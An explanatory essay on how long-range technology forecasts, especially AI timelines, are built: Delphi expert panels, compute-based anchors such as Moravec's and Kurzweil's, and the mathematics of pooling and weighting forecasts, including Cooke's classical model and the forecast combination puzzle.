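# Expert judgement and subjective weights in long-range technology forecasts, compared with compute-based forecasting

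## What is being forecast, and where judgement enters

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate when a technology that does not yet exist, or is still too expensive to matter, will arrive, usually ten to fifty years ahead. Planners have long wanted such estimates for energy technologies, and in recent years much of the effort has gone into *AI timelines*, forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match people at most of their work. In both fields, forecasters have several models, or several experts who disagree, and no data that would settle which of them is right. One common response is to merge them into a single forecast by giving each a *subjective weight*, a number chosen by judgement that sets how much it counts. For AI, the main alternative is to extrapolate the growth of computing power. This is partly more objective, but getting from a measured trend to a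 date still takes judgement, so a useful comparison of the two methods has to examine where judgement enters each.

### Why a curve and not a date

A planner given only a date such as 2045 can't tell whether the forecaster thinks 2035 is nearly out of the question or only a little less likely, and that may decide whether to start preparing now. The uncertainty also grows with distance. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts to date future developments for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. On average, the middle half of the answers for a development spanned about as many years as lay between the present and its median date, with about a third of that span before the median and the rest after it. For a development with a median date of 2000, then 36 years off, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988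 to about 2024.

Forecasters usually state their view as a cumulative curve. Its height at year t is the probability that the technology will have arrived by then, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year of arrival. The curve never falls. The *median* is the year at which it crosses 50%. The 10–90% range runs from the year it crosses 10% to the year it crosses 90%, so the forecaster gives an 80% chance to arrival within the range, 10% to earlier arrival, and 10% to later arrival or none at all.

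A real example is the combined forecast made in January 2023 by Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on forecasting platforms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this forecast implied about a 28% chance of human-level or economically transformative AI by 2030, and a median of around 2043. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so the forecast gave about a 22% chance of arrival after 2030 but by 2043. Quoting only the median would leave out the chance of more than one in four that the team gave to arrival within seven years.

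Some curves never reach 100%, because the forecaster allows that the event may never happen. Gordon and Helmer's science panel gave a median of 2020 and an upper quartile of "never" for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence.

For reliable weather forecasts, Gordon and Helmer's panel gave a median of 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Those quartiles show how much the experts disagreed about the year at which the odds became even, not how unsure each expert was. Measuring an expert's own uncertainty requires a second point on that person's probability curve, which Gordon and Helmer asked for on several panels. Typically, the year of 90% confidence was 1.8 times as far off as the year of 50% confidence, so an expert who saw even odds in twenty years would want about thirty-six years to be 90% sure. All the members of a panel could therefore agree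 on the year of even odds and still be very uncertain individually.

All these probabilities are degrees of belief. The technology arrives once or not at all, so no single outcome can show that 28% was the right number. Over many forecasts, one can check a forecaster's *calibration*, meaning whether events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of human-level AI to check.

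### Asking experts

Forecasters have produced such curves by asking experts, by extrapolating a measured input such as computing power, or by combining several models with weights. These methods came into use for long-range forecasts in roughly that order.

The systematic questioning of experts owes most to RAND's *Delphi* technique, which RAND dates to the late 1940s. Daye (2018), drawing on the original reports, RAND's archives and interviews, describes designs that kept changing over the first two decades. Demand grew in the 1960s. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) observed that public and private planners were planning further ahead and wanted something better than haphazard intuition.

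For the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The experimenters avoided face-to-face debate so that oratory and prominent names would not sway the respondents. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel first proposed possible breakthroughs, which the experimenters cut down to 49. Each member then spread probability over a series of periods for each breakthrough, and the experimenters used this to find the year by which it had a 50% chance of having happened. In later rounds, they told the panel the majority's view and asked dissenters for their reasons.

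Judgement enters here well before any expert names a date, because someone has to pick the panel and word the questions. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The automation panel had to estimate when a machine would be able to comprehend a standard IQ test and score above 150. In the third round the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the fourth round Gordon and Helmer added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. The respondents had also gone through another round by then, so the new wording may not explain the whole change, but a vague question can clearly produce what looks like disagreement about technology.

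Someone then has to decide how much each answer counts. Taking the median weights every respondent equally. Gordon and Helmer thought that less informed answers had diluted those of the specialists, and they suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each item. They also recognised that one person's self-rating is hard to compare with another's, and that it was unclear how a formula should use either. RAND tested the procedure in a large set of experiments in 1968, which Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) credits many of the 1964 predictions with having come true, but it is a favourable retrospective and does not score them.

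### Extrapolating computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec took a different approach. In the early 1970s he found that his laboratory's mainframe could not do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, and he concluded that hardware speed determined how fast AI could progress. If so, a forecaster needs a requirement, meaning the amount of computing that human-level performance takes, and a trend that shows when machines will reach it.

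Moravec based his hardware requirement on the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he reasoned that the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion per image and handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he used the trend in hardware to predict that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s. He had been more optimistic in his early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he put the gap between computers and nervous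 systems at a factor of a million, thought it could be closed in ten years, and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast with a different estimate of the computing power required. The appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The units are not quite the same, but if we treat them as equal, Kurzweil's estimate is 100 times Moravec's.

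Suppose now that everyone agrees on the trend. The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, on Moravec's figures; call it 3 million. Kurzweil, in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, had computer speed per unit of cost doubling every year. With a fixed budget, the wait is then

years = log₂(requirement ÷ present capacity).

Moravec's requirement is 33 times the 1998 capacity, which takes five doublings, so the date is 2003. Kurzweil's is about 3,300 times the 1998 capacity, which takes nearly twelve, so the date is 2010. Both calculations use the same data and growth rate, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from the choice of required capacity. Data on computer prices provide no evidence about which requirement is right.

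The budget is another choice. Moravec's date was about two decades later than 2003 because he was asking about cheap machines. Kurzweil asked about $1,000 worth of computing and arrived at 2023. Their agreement on the 2020s is less reassuring than it looks, because their requirements were a hundredfold apart. To reach similar dates, they must also have differed on the trend or on what counts as cheap.

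A more basic doubt is whether hardware is the constraint at all. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were sufficient but the theory was missing. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy jokingly estimated the shortfall at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Kurzweil partly conceded the point in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he said that the arrival of the hardware was generally accepted and that the software was the more controversial question.

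### Weighting several anchors

Suppose a forecaster in 1998 saw some merit in all three views and gave them these invented weights: 45% to Moravec's requirement, 35% to Kurzweil's and 20% to McCarthy's position, which implies no date. On the supercomputer trend above, the cumulative probability is zero until 2003, when it rises to 45%. It rises to 80% in 2010 and stays there, so the median is 2010. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from Kurzweil to Moravec, the first step reaches 55% and the median moves to 2003. Real forecasts put a spread around each requirement, so their curves are smoother and their medians seldom jump like that. But the median still depends on the weights, which forecasters set by judgement rather than measurement.

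*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared different estimates of the brain's processing power. Forecasts that formally weight several reference quantities became prominent in AI from 2020, with the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An *anchor* here is a reference quantity or model from which a forecaster derives a forecast.

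Moravec and Kurzweil measured computing power as a speed, in operations per second. Newer forecasts instead estimate the total computation needed for training, the long computation that adjusts an AI system to data and gives it its abilities. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS or FLOP/s is a speed.) *Compute* is the informal word for computing resources. The older speeds convert to totals when multiplied by time. For example, a brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10²⁵ in all. A forecaster who takes that total as the compute needed to train a human-level system is using a lifetime anchor, and must also judge whether a machine would learn as efficiently as a child.

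Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters often work with *effective compute*, which is the available computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has ten times as much hardware as before and needs only a third of the operations for a given result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the trend partly an estimate, because efficiency gains can't be looked up the way chip prices can. Sarma and colleagues note that these gains are hard to forecast, especially where companies keep their techniques private.

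*Anchoring bias* is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has just seen. It is unrelated to the anchors discussed here, which a forecaster chooses on purpose and can defend or drop. The bias is involuntary and can affect any of the three methods. Delphi is an obvious place to suspect it. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the spread between quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its previous size. The respondents may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have drifted towards a majority figure that the experimenters had shown them. Gordon and Helmer themselves wrote of a mild, anonymous social pressure, but they had also reworded some questions and lost some panel members along the way, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

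### Three targets that sound alike

A median also means little until one knows what it is the median of. Three terms recur in AI forecasting.

*Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea in 2016, and later forecasters have often defined it more concretely as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive work. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), in surveys by the research project AI Impacts, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition; Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

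The same label can have different definitions, even within one report. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task. In their chapter on definitions, they describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much less demanding definition taken from an older survey. Language models drafted most of the text and researchers at RAND checked it, which may or may not explain the inconsistency. A reader who took a median from one survey and a definition from the other would misread the forecast without noticing.

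The choice of what to forecast can move the median by decades, even within a single survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median year was 2047 for HLMI, which was defined in terms of tasks, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which was defined in terms of occupations. It is fair to ask whether both answers can be right, but the 69-year gap is not a disagreement between optimists and pessimists, since both medians came from the same population of researchers. Someone who found the two dates in separate sources could easily make that mistake.

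If one event cannot happen without another, a consistent forecaster's curve for the dependent event must lie on or below the curve for the other at every date, and its median cannot be earlier. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages of this kind: a capability first exists, companies then build it into products and workflows, and it later measurably changes the economy. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after firms first adopted it, although software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore agree on both dates.

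People most often want to compare forecasts from different kinds of method, and these comparisons are even harder. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, had a median of about 2033 for AGI, while the survey's median for HLMI was 2047. The two forecasts differ in both what they predict and when they were made. Metaculus has to settle its questions by criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. The survey was also more than two years older, and expectations had been moving earlier. Some of the fourteen-year gap may well be real disagreement between forecasters and AI researchers, but measuring how much would require asking both groups about the same event at the same time and comparing their whole probability curves.

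## The mathematics of combining several forecasts into one

Suppose several forecasters answer the same question, each with a full cumulative distribution Fᵢ(t). Combining these curves requires weights wᵢ that sum to 1 and a *pooling rule*, the formula that applies the weights. The choice of rule can change the result as much as the choice of weights.

### Three pooling rules

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities at each date:

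F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t).

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call it the prevalent method. If every forecaster is sure that the event will happen eventually, the pool's mean date μ is the weighted average of the forecasters' mean dates μᵢ, and its variance is

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

Here Σ wᵢσᵢ² is the weighted average of the forecasters' own variances, and Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² measures how far apart their means are. Disagreement between the means therefore always increases the variance of the pooled forecast. The pool also keeps each forecaster's tails, scaled down by that forecaster's weight. A forecaster with a weight of 20% who sees a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 adds six percentage points to the pooled probability of arrival by that year, whatever the others think.

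The *geometric mean of odds* works with odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. It multiplies the forecasters' odds together after raising each to the power of its weight:

F(t)/(1 − F(t)) = Π [Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t))]^wᵢ.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Take forecasts of 99% and 10% with equal weights. The linear pool gives 54.5%. The odds are 99 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is the square root of 11, or about 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%. This is higher than the linear result because 99% is much further from even odds than 10% is. If the first forecaster moves to 99.9%, the linear pool rises only to 54.95%, but the geometric mean of odds rises to 91%. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reason for the extra 0.9 percentage points, but harmful if the forecaster is just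 overconfident. In a geometric pool, a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 overrides all the others, however small its weight. A linear pool can give a 20% weight to McCarthy's view, which gives no date, and leave the other 80% intact. If his view were entered into a geometric pool as a probability of zero, the combined forecast would stay at zero forever.

Someone who averages the experts' 10% dates, then their medians, then their 90% dates is *averaging quantiles*. If Qᵢ(p) is the year by which forecaster i reaches probability p, the rule is

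Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p).

Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the simple average of quantiles has the same mean as the simple average of probabilities and a lower variance. Quantile averaging can fail when a forecaster allows that the event may never happen, because that forecaster's cumulative probability may never reach 90%, which would leave no 90th-percentile year to average.

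Two invented forecasts illustrate the differences. Forecaster A has a median of 2035 and a 10–90% range of 2030 to 2040. Forecaster B has a median of 2065 and a 10–90% range of 2045 to 2085. Both curves are logistic, so the log-odds rise linearly with time, which makes the arithmetic easy.

| Rule, equal weights | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Median if B's weight rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
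| Linear pool | 2031 | 2041 | 2078 | 2050 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2033 | 2041 | 2049 | 2043 |
| Averaged quantiles | 2038 | 2050 | 2063 | 2053 |

The linear pool covers nearly every date that either forecaster thought possible. The geometric mean of odds leaves only a 10% chance of arrival after 2049, although B put that chance at 85%. A's range is a quarter as wide as B's, so A's log-odds change four times as fast, and A has four times B's influence on the date at which the pooled odds become even. The geometric mean therefore gives more influence to the more confident forecaster, even though the nominal weights are equal.

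The linear pool's median is also 2041, because A gives a 93% probability by that year and B gives 7%, which average to 50%. But the pool's cumulative probability barely rises between A's dates and B's, so moving ten percentage points of weight from A to B shifts its median by nine years. The other two medians move by two or three years. When a group has split into two camps, the linear pool's median is therefore very sensitive to the weights.

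Gneiting and Ranjan treat such rules as members of one family, in which the forecaster transforms each probability, averages the results and transforms back. They also point out that the linear pool produces the same forecast whether it is applied to cumulative probabilities or to probabilities per year, while a nonlinear formula changes form between the two. A forecaster who took the geometric mean therefore needs to say which kind of probability they averaged.

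The evidence on averaging quantiles conflicts. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities for forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both where the averaged probabilities were overconfident and where they were underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, took 49 studies in which panels of experts had judged technical quantities and tested whether each combination's stated probabilities were consistent with the true values. At the 5% level, he rejected the averaged quantiles in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2. A plausible reason for the conflict is that economists forecasting growth share most of their data and seldom disagree wildly, whereas technical experts may give ranges that hardly overlap. Averaging the ends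 of such ranges removes most of the disagreement from the combined forecast. Forecasts of AI or fusion power look more like those in Cooke's studies.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each date, which limits how far one eccentric forecast can move the result. With an odd number of experts, the combined curve reaches 50% at the median of their individual median dates, the figure that Gordon and Helmer reported.

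### What a weight means

A 30% weight can be the probability that a model's assumptions are true. When the weight is on a person, it usually expresses trust, but it can also be a score the person earned on earlier questions. These three meanings need different treatment, and forecasters often don't say which one they mean.

If exactly one of several models is correct, the rules of probability require the linear pool. The chance of arrival by year t is the probability that each model is correct times the chance of arrival by t if it is, summed over all the models. A forecaster who treats the weights as probabilities must also update them as evidence comes in. For example, if rival models A and B start with 50% each and 2041 ends without the technology, an outcome that had a 7% chance under A and a 93% chance under B, Bayes' theorem cuts A's weight to 7%.

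Weights on anchors for AI forecasts are hard to interpret as probabilities that each anchor is correct. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power may both be wrong, and a developer might reach human-level AI by a route unrelated to either. The weights can be probabilities only if the forecaster defines the anchors so that at most one can be correct and reserves some weight for the possibility that none is.

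Two forecasters can give different probabilities, say 80% and 30%, without either being wrong, because they have seen different evidence. Ideally, according to Gneiting and Ranjan, one would pool their information and derive a new forecast from it, but forecasters usually report only their probabilities. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which those probabilities carry none of the experts' information. Two experts each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ. Each expert can only say 50%. Anyone who knew both results would be certain of the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

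*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists being "externally Bayesian" among the reasons advocates give for pooling people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. If everyone agrees that a new result triples the odds of arrival by 2040, the pooled odds also triple, because the weights add up to 1. The group therefore gets the same answer whether it updates before or after pooling. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. The advantage depends on agreement about the evidence. If one forecaster expected the result and another thought it nearly impossible, the result is also evidence about whom to trust, and a geometric pool with fixed weights ignores that.

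An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues instead for the linear pool, using a simple case. One expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you have no idea whom to believe. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If you think one expert has the right model and the other is mistaken, 5.5% is correct, by the same argument as for rival models. If both are careful people who have already allowed for their own possible errors, the case for 5.5% is much weaker, and a well-supported low probability should count for more than it does in the linear pool.

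You can use forecasters' scores on past questions to decide how much weight to give each of them, but the scores don't determine which formula should combine their forecasts. Cooke's method, described below, uses scores to set the weights in a linear pool.

### Forecasts that share their errors

Whatever the rule, adding more forecasts helps only so far as they make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters each estimate a date, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in their average:

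σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. If the errors are independent, the equally weighted average of n forecasts has error variance σ²/n. If they are correlated, n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.8, five forecasters are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones, and the error variance of their average is 0.84σ². Adding more forecasters at that correlation hardly helps, since a hundred are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones and no number can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, five forecasters are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

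A survey of thousands of researchers can have a very small sampling error and still be badly wrong, because the researchers may share errors from having read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of their average opinion, but it doesn't reveal how much error they share. Agreement doesn't rule out shared error either, because forecasters with a common error agree just as closely as forecasters who are all right. Measuring ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, requires a run of resolved questions, which we don't have for human-level AI, so any value of ρ is a guess.

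### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Averaging different well-calibrated forecasts produces an uncalibrated one. Gneiting and Ranjan credit Hora with proving in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated whenever both have some weight, and they cite their own 2010 paper for the corresponding result on yes-or-no events. Their 2011 theorem covers both cases and shows the direction of the error.

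Let Z be the height of a forecaster's cumulative curve at the date the event happens. If the forecaster is calibrated, then over many forecasts Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of events falling before the 10% date and half before the median, so its variance is 1/12. The height of the linear pool at the same date is the weighted average of the individual heights, Σ wᵢZᵢ. Averaging variables that are not perfectly correlated reduces the variance, as in the formula for shared errors. With two equally weighted forecasts whose heights have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to three-quarters of 1/12. The pooled heights therefore cluster around 0.5. Events land in the centre of the pooled curve more often than its probabilities imply, and in the tails less often, so the curve is too wide.

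Gneiting and Ranjan argue that the linear pool has worked so well because the forecasts people put into it are often too narrow, and the pool's widening cancels some of that overconfidence. The size of the correction depends on how much the forecasters disagree, which need not match how overconfident they are, so there is no correction when overconfident forecasters all give the same forecast.

Forecasters who have data can correct the width of a pooled forecast directly. The *beta-transformed linear pool* passes the pooled probability through an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β set how far it narrows or widens the forecast. With α = β = 1, nothing changes. With α = β = 2, a pooled 10% becomes 2.8% and a pooled 90% becomes 97.2%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts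 of when an event will occur, as AI timelines do, and estimates α, β and the weights from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of past events to use for this, but someone forecasting fusion power or human-level AI would have to choose α and β by judgement, as well as the weights.

### When to push the result toward 0 or 1

*Extremizing* applies the same kind of correction to a single probability by moving the averaged forecast toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes it as a widely used way to improve simple averages, and explains it by the different information that forecasters hold.

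Suppose the prior probability of an event is 50%, and two forecasters who have seen separate evidence both say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both return 80%, since each rule leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged. But each forecaster has found evidence that multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the event happens, the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%. If both forecasters had instead relied on the same article, the combined probability would still be 80%.

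The right adjustment also depends on the prior. If the prior probability was 90%, the odds were 9. If two forecasters then each found independent evidence that cut the odds to 4, or 80%, combining their evidence cuts the odds to 16/9, or 64%, which is further from 1 than either forecast. Pushing the combined forecast toward 0 or 1 is therefore a shortcut that assumes a prior near 50%, and the more general rule is to push it away from the prior.

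Neyman and Roughgarden analysed that rule for forecasts of a numerical quantity, such as next year's growth. They compared each way of combining forecasts with the best forecast someone with all the experts' information could make, and calculated how much of that person's improvement over the prior each method guarantees. Their guarantees assume, roughly, that each further expert's information adds less than the one before. For five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees about 34%, and averaging and then moving the result away from the prior guarantees about 41%. This last method multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a factor that approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. In their example, growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.3%. Using 1.73 for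 illustration, the adjusted forecast is about 0.1%.

These guarantees cover the worst case, for someone who does not know how the experts' information overlaps, and anyone who does know can do better. Neyman and Roughgarden show that it is best not to push the average at all when the experts all have the same information, and to push it a lot when their information is independent. If five experts each see one of five independent components of a sum, and each expects zero from the other four, their average is a fifth of the true total and should be multiplied by five.

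The case for extremizing, which means moving a combined probability closer to 0 or 1, is weaker for AI timelines because the forecasters mostly work from the same public evidence and many have read each other's reports. It is weaker still when one person has weighted several anchors, because the anchors do not come from separate observers with private information.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988 that experts should be weighted by their performance on a test. *Expert elicitation* points out that elicitation is usually for questions that existing data cannot answer, so the quality of the answers is hard to check. Cooke's *classical model* addresses this by adding questions whose answers the analysts can check. It has five steps.

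1. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also a set of *seed questions* from the same field. The experts don't know the true values for the seeds, but the analysts have them or soon will. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 seeds each. Experts typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity.

2. The analysts compute a *calibration score*. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from those shares at least as much as this one did. For N seeds, with sⱼ the observed share in a bin and pⱼ the expected one, the analysts compare 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

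3. They compute an *information score*, which is higher the more tightly an expert's percentiles concentrate the probability, relative to a flat background distribution over the range that the whole panel's answers span.

4. They multiply the two scores.

5. They set a cutoff and give zero weight to every expert whose calibration score is below it. In the usual version they choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds. The remaining experts' products, rescaled to add up to 1, become the weights in a linear pool.

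The calibration score penalizes poor calibration heavily. An expert with ten seeds whose true values all fall inside the 5–95% ranges, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. An expert with three true values below the ranges, three above, and two on each side of the median inside them scores about 0.002, so the first expert's weight is some 300 times as large before information is taken into account. Colson and Cooke report that calibration scores commonly vary by four orders of magnitude within a small panel, while a factor of two in information is noteworthy. An expert therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. In 12 of the 33 studies, one version of the performance-weighted combination was identical to the best single expert.

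Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on these 33 studies, all from 2006 or later. Performance weights did better in all but one study when tested on the same seed questions used to set them, which is weak evidence because the weights were fitted to those answers. True values for the questions of interest seldom become available, so Colson and Cooke split each study's seed questions, set the weights on one part and tested them on the rest. With 80% of the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. The average advantage was a factor of 1.44, well below the 3.36 found when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

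The gain from performance weighting came entirely from narrower distributions. On new seed questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because calibration scores vary so much between experts. A planner who worries about being unprepared if a technology arrives early may not think the narrower distributions justify the loss.

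Other researchers have been less convinced by the method. Clemen, who first asked how it performs on unseen questions, dropped one seed at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then on 40 and found no significant advantage. Cooke replies that dropping single seeds is biased against performance weights. For example, if one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin has come up heads and tails equally often, the two experts have equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combined forecast for the removed tail falls from 50% to 32%. Over ten tosses, this cuts the method's likelihood score to about a hundredth of its proper value.

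The bias is real and weakens the null results, but it does not make them evidence for performance weights. Colson and Cooke also found that different teams' programs produced conflicting results, including for analyses Cooke had published earlier. They used code they had checked against the standard software, but Cooke invented the method, and they judged it by the same scores it uses to set the weights. In the largest test on a different measure, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions came from re-splitting the seeds of 62 studies in every possible way, so they are far from independent.

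The calibration of the best expert predicted the method's advantage in a given study, with a rank correlation of 0.50, but the number of experts and the number of seeds did not. The method seems to help mainly when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. Selecting *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, follows the same logic. Colson and Cooke note that this selection in effect gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in the project that produced them.

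The Classical Model is hard to apply to long-range forecasts because the answers to its seed questions must be available soon. An expert on AI, for example, might be asked about next year's chip prices or benchmark results. The validation studies test whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, so they can't show that an expert who is well calibrated about next year is also well calibrated about 2050. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the method "fairly demanding" even for ordinary uses.

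### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have tried for decades to improve on the simple average of several forecasts, with disappointing results. Weights that should be optimal often do worse than equal ones. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts that they had found the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted least to the data.

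Part of the explanation is that even the best weights improve little on equal ones. Suppose models A and B use the same data and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while model C's errors are independent of both, and all three have error variance σ². With equal weights, the average has an error variance of 0.53σ². The best weights, about a quarter each for A and B and a half for C, reduce it to 0.49σ², an improvement of less than a tenth. But an analyst with a short record in which A happened to do well might put 60% on A and 20% on each of the others, which would raise the variance to 0.66σ², nearly a quarter worse than with equal weights.

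Estimation error of this kind is the best-studied explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews work showing that estimated weights can be further from the optimum than equal weights are. It adds that even accurate estimates can go out of date, because the world may change after the analyst fits the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights on the same models must be surprisingly different before the difference in accuracy is meaningful, because variability in the models themselves easily obscures it.

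The forecast combination puzzle and Cooke's results, which seem to contradict it, come from different situations. The puzzle arises when competing forecasts are of similar quality, so the optimal weights are close to equal and estimating them mainly adds noise. In Cooke's panels, some experts are severely overconfident, and removing them considerably improves the combined forecast even if the remaining weights are rough. Studies of the puzzle also mostly score single-number predictions, while Cooke scores whole probability distributions.

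Long-range forecasters usually have no record from which to estimate weights. Weights chosen by judgement avoid the noise of a short data series, but they have their own errors, and the arithmetic for A, B and C also applies to them. It supports equal weights unless the forecaster has a strong reason to depart from them, such as a known overlap between two models or clear evidence that one is poor.

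Equal weights are not neutral, however, because the weight each view receives depends on how the forecaster draws up the list. Equal weights on Moravec, Kurzweil and McCarthy put two-thirds of the total on the view that hardware sets the date. Adding Moravec's earlier and more optimistic estimate as a fourth entry raises that share to three-quarters without any new evidence about hardware.

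## Experiments on how people choose weights and probabilities

How a forecaster lists views can affect the result even if the forecaster does not intend to weight them equally. In experiments, people who spread probability over a list tend to stay too close to an even split, and people who weight several considerations give more weight to those the list describes in more detail. Estimates also stay too close to numbers people have just seen, and the ranges people give are usually too narrow. Many of these experiments used students or online volunteers and questions with known answers, so they are better evidence that these errors exist than of their size in specialists' forecasts.

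### How the list affects the weights

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an even split over whatever events the analyst lists. They call this *partition dependence*. For example, an even split gives Sunday a 50% chance of being the hottest day of next week if the listed events are "Sunday" and "not Sunday", but 14% if they are the seven days of the week. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

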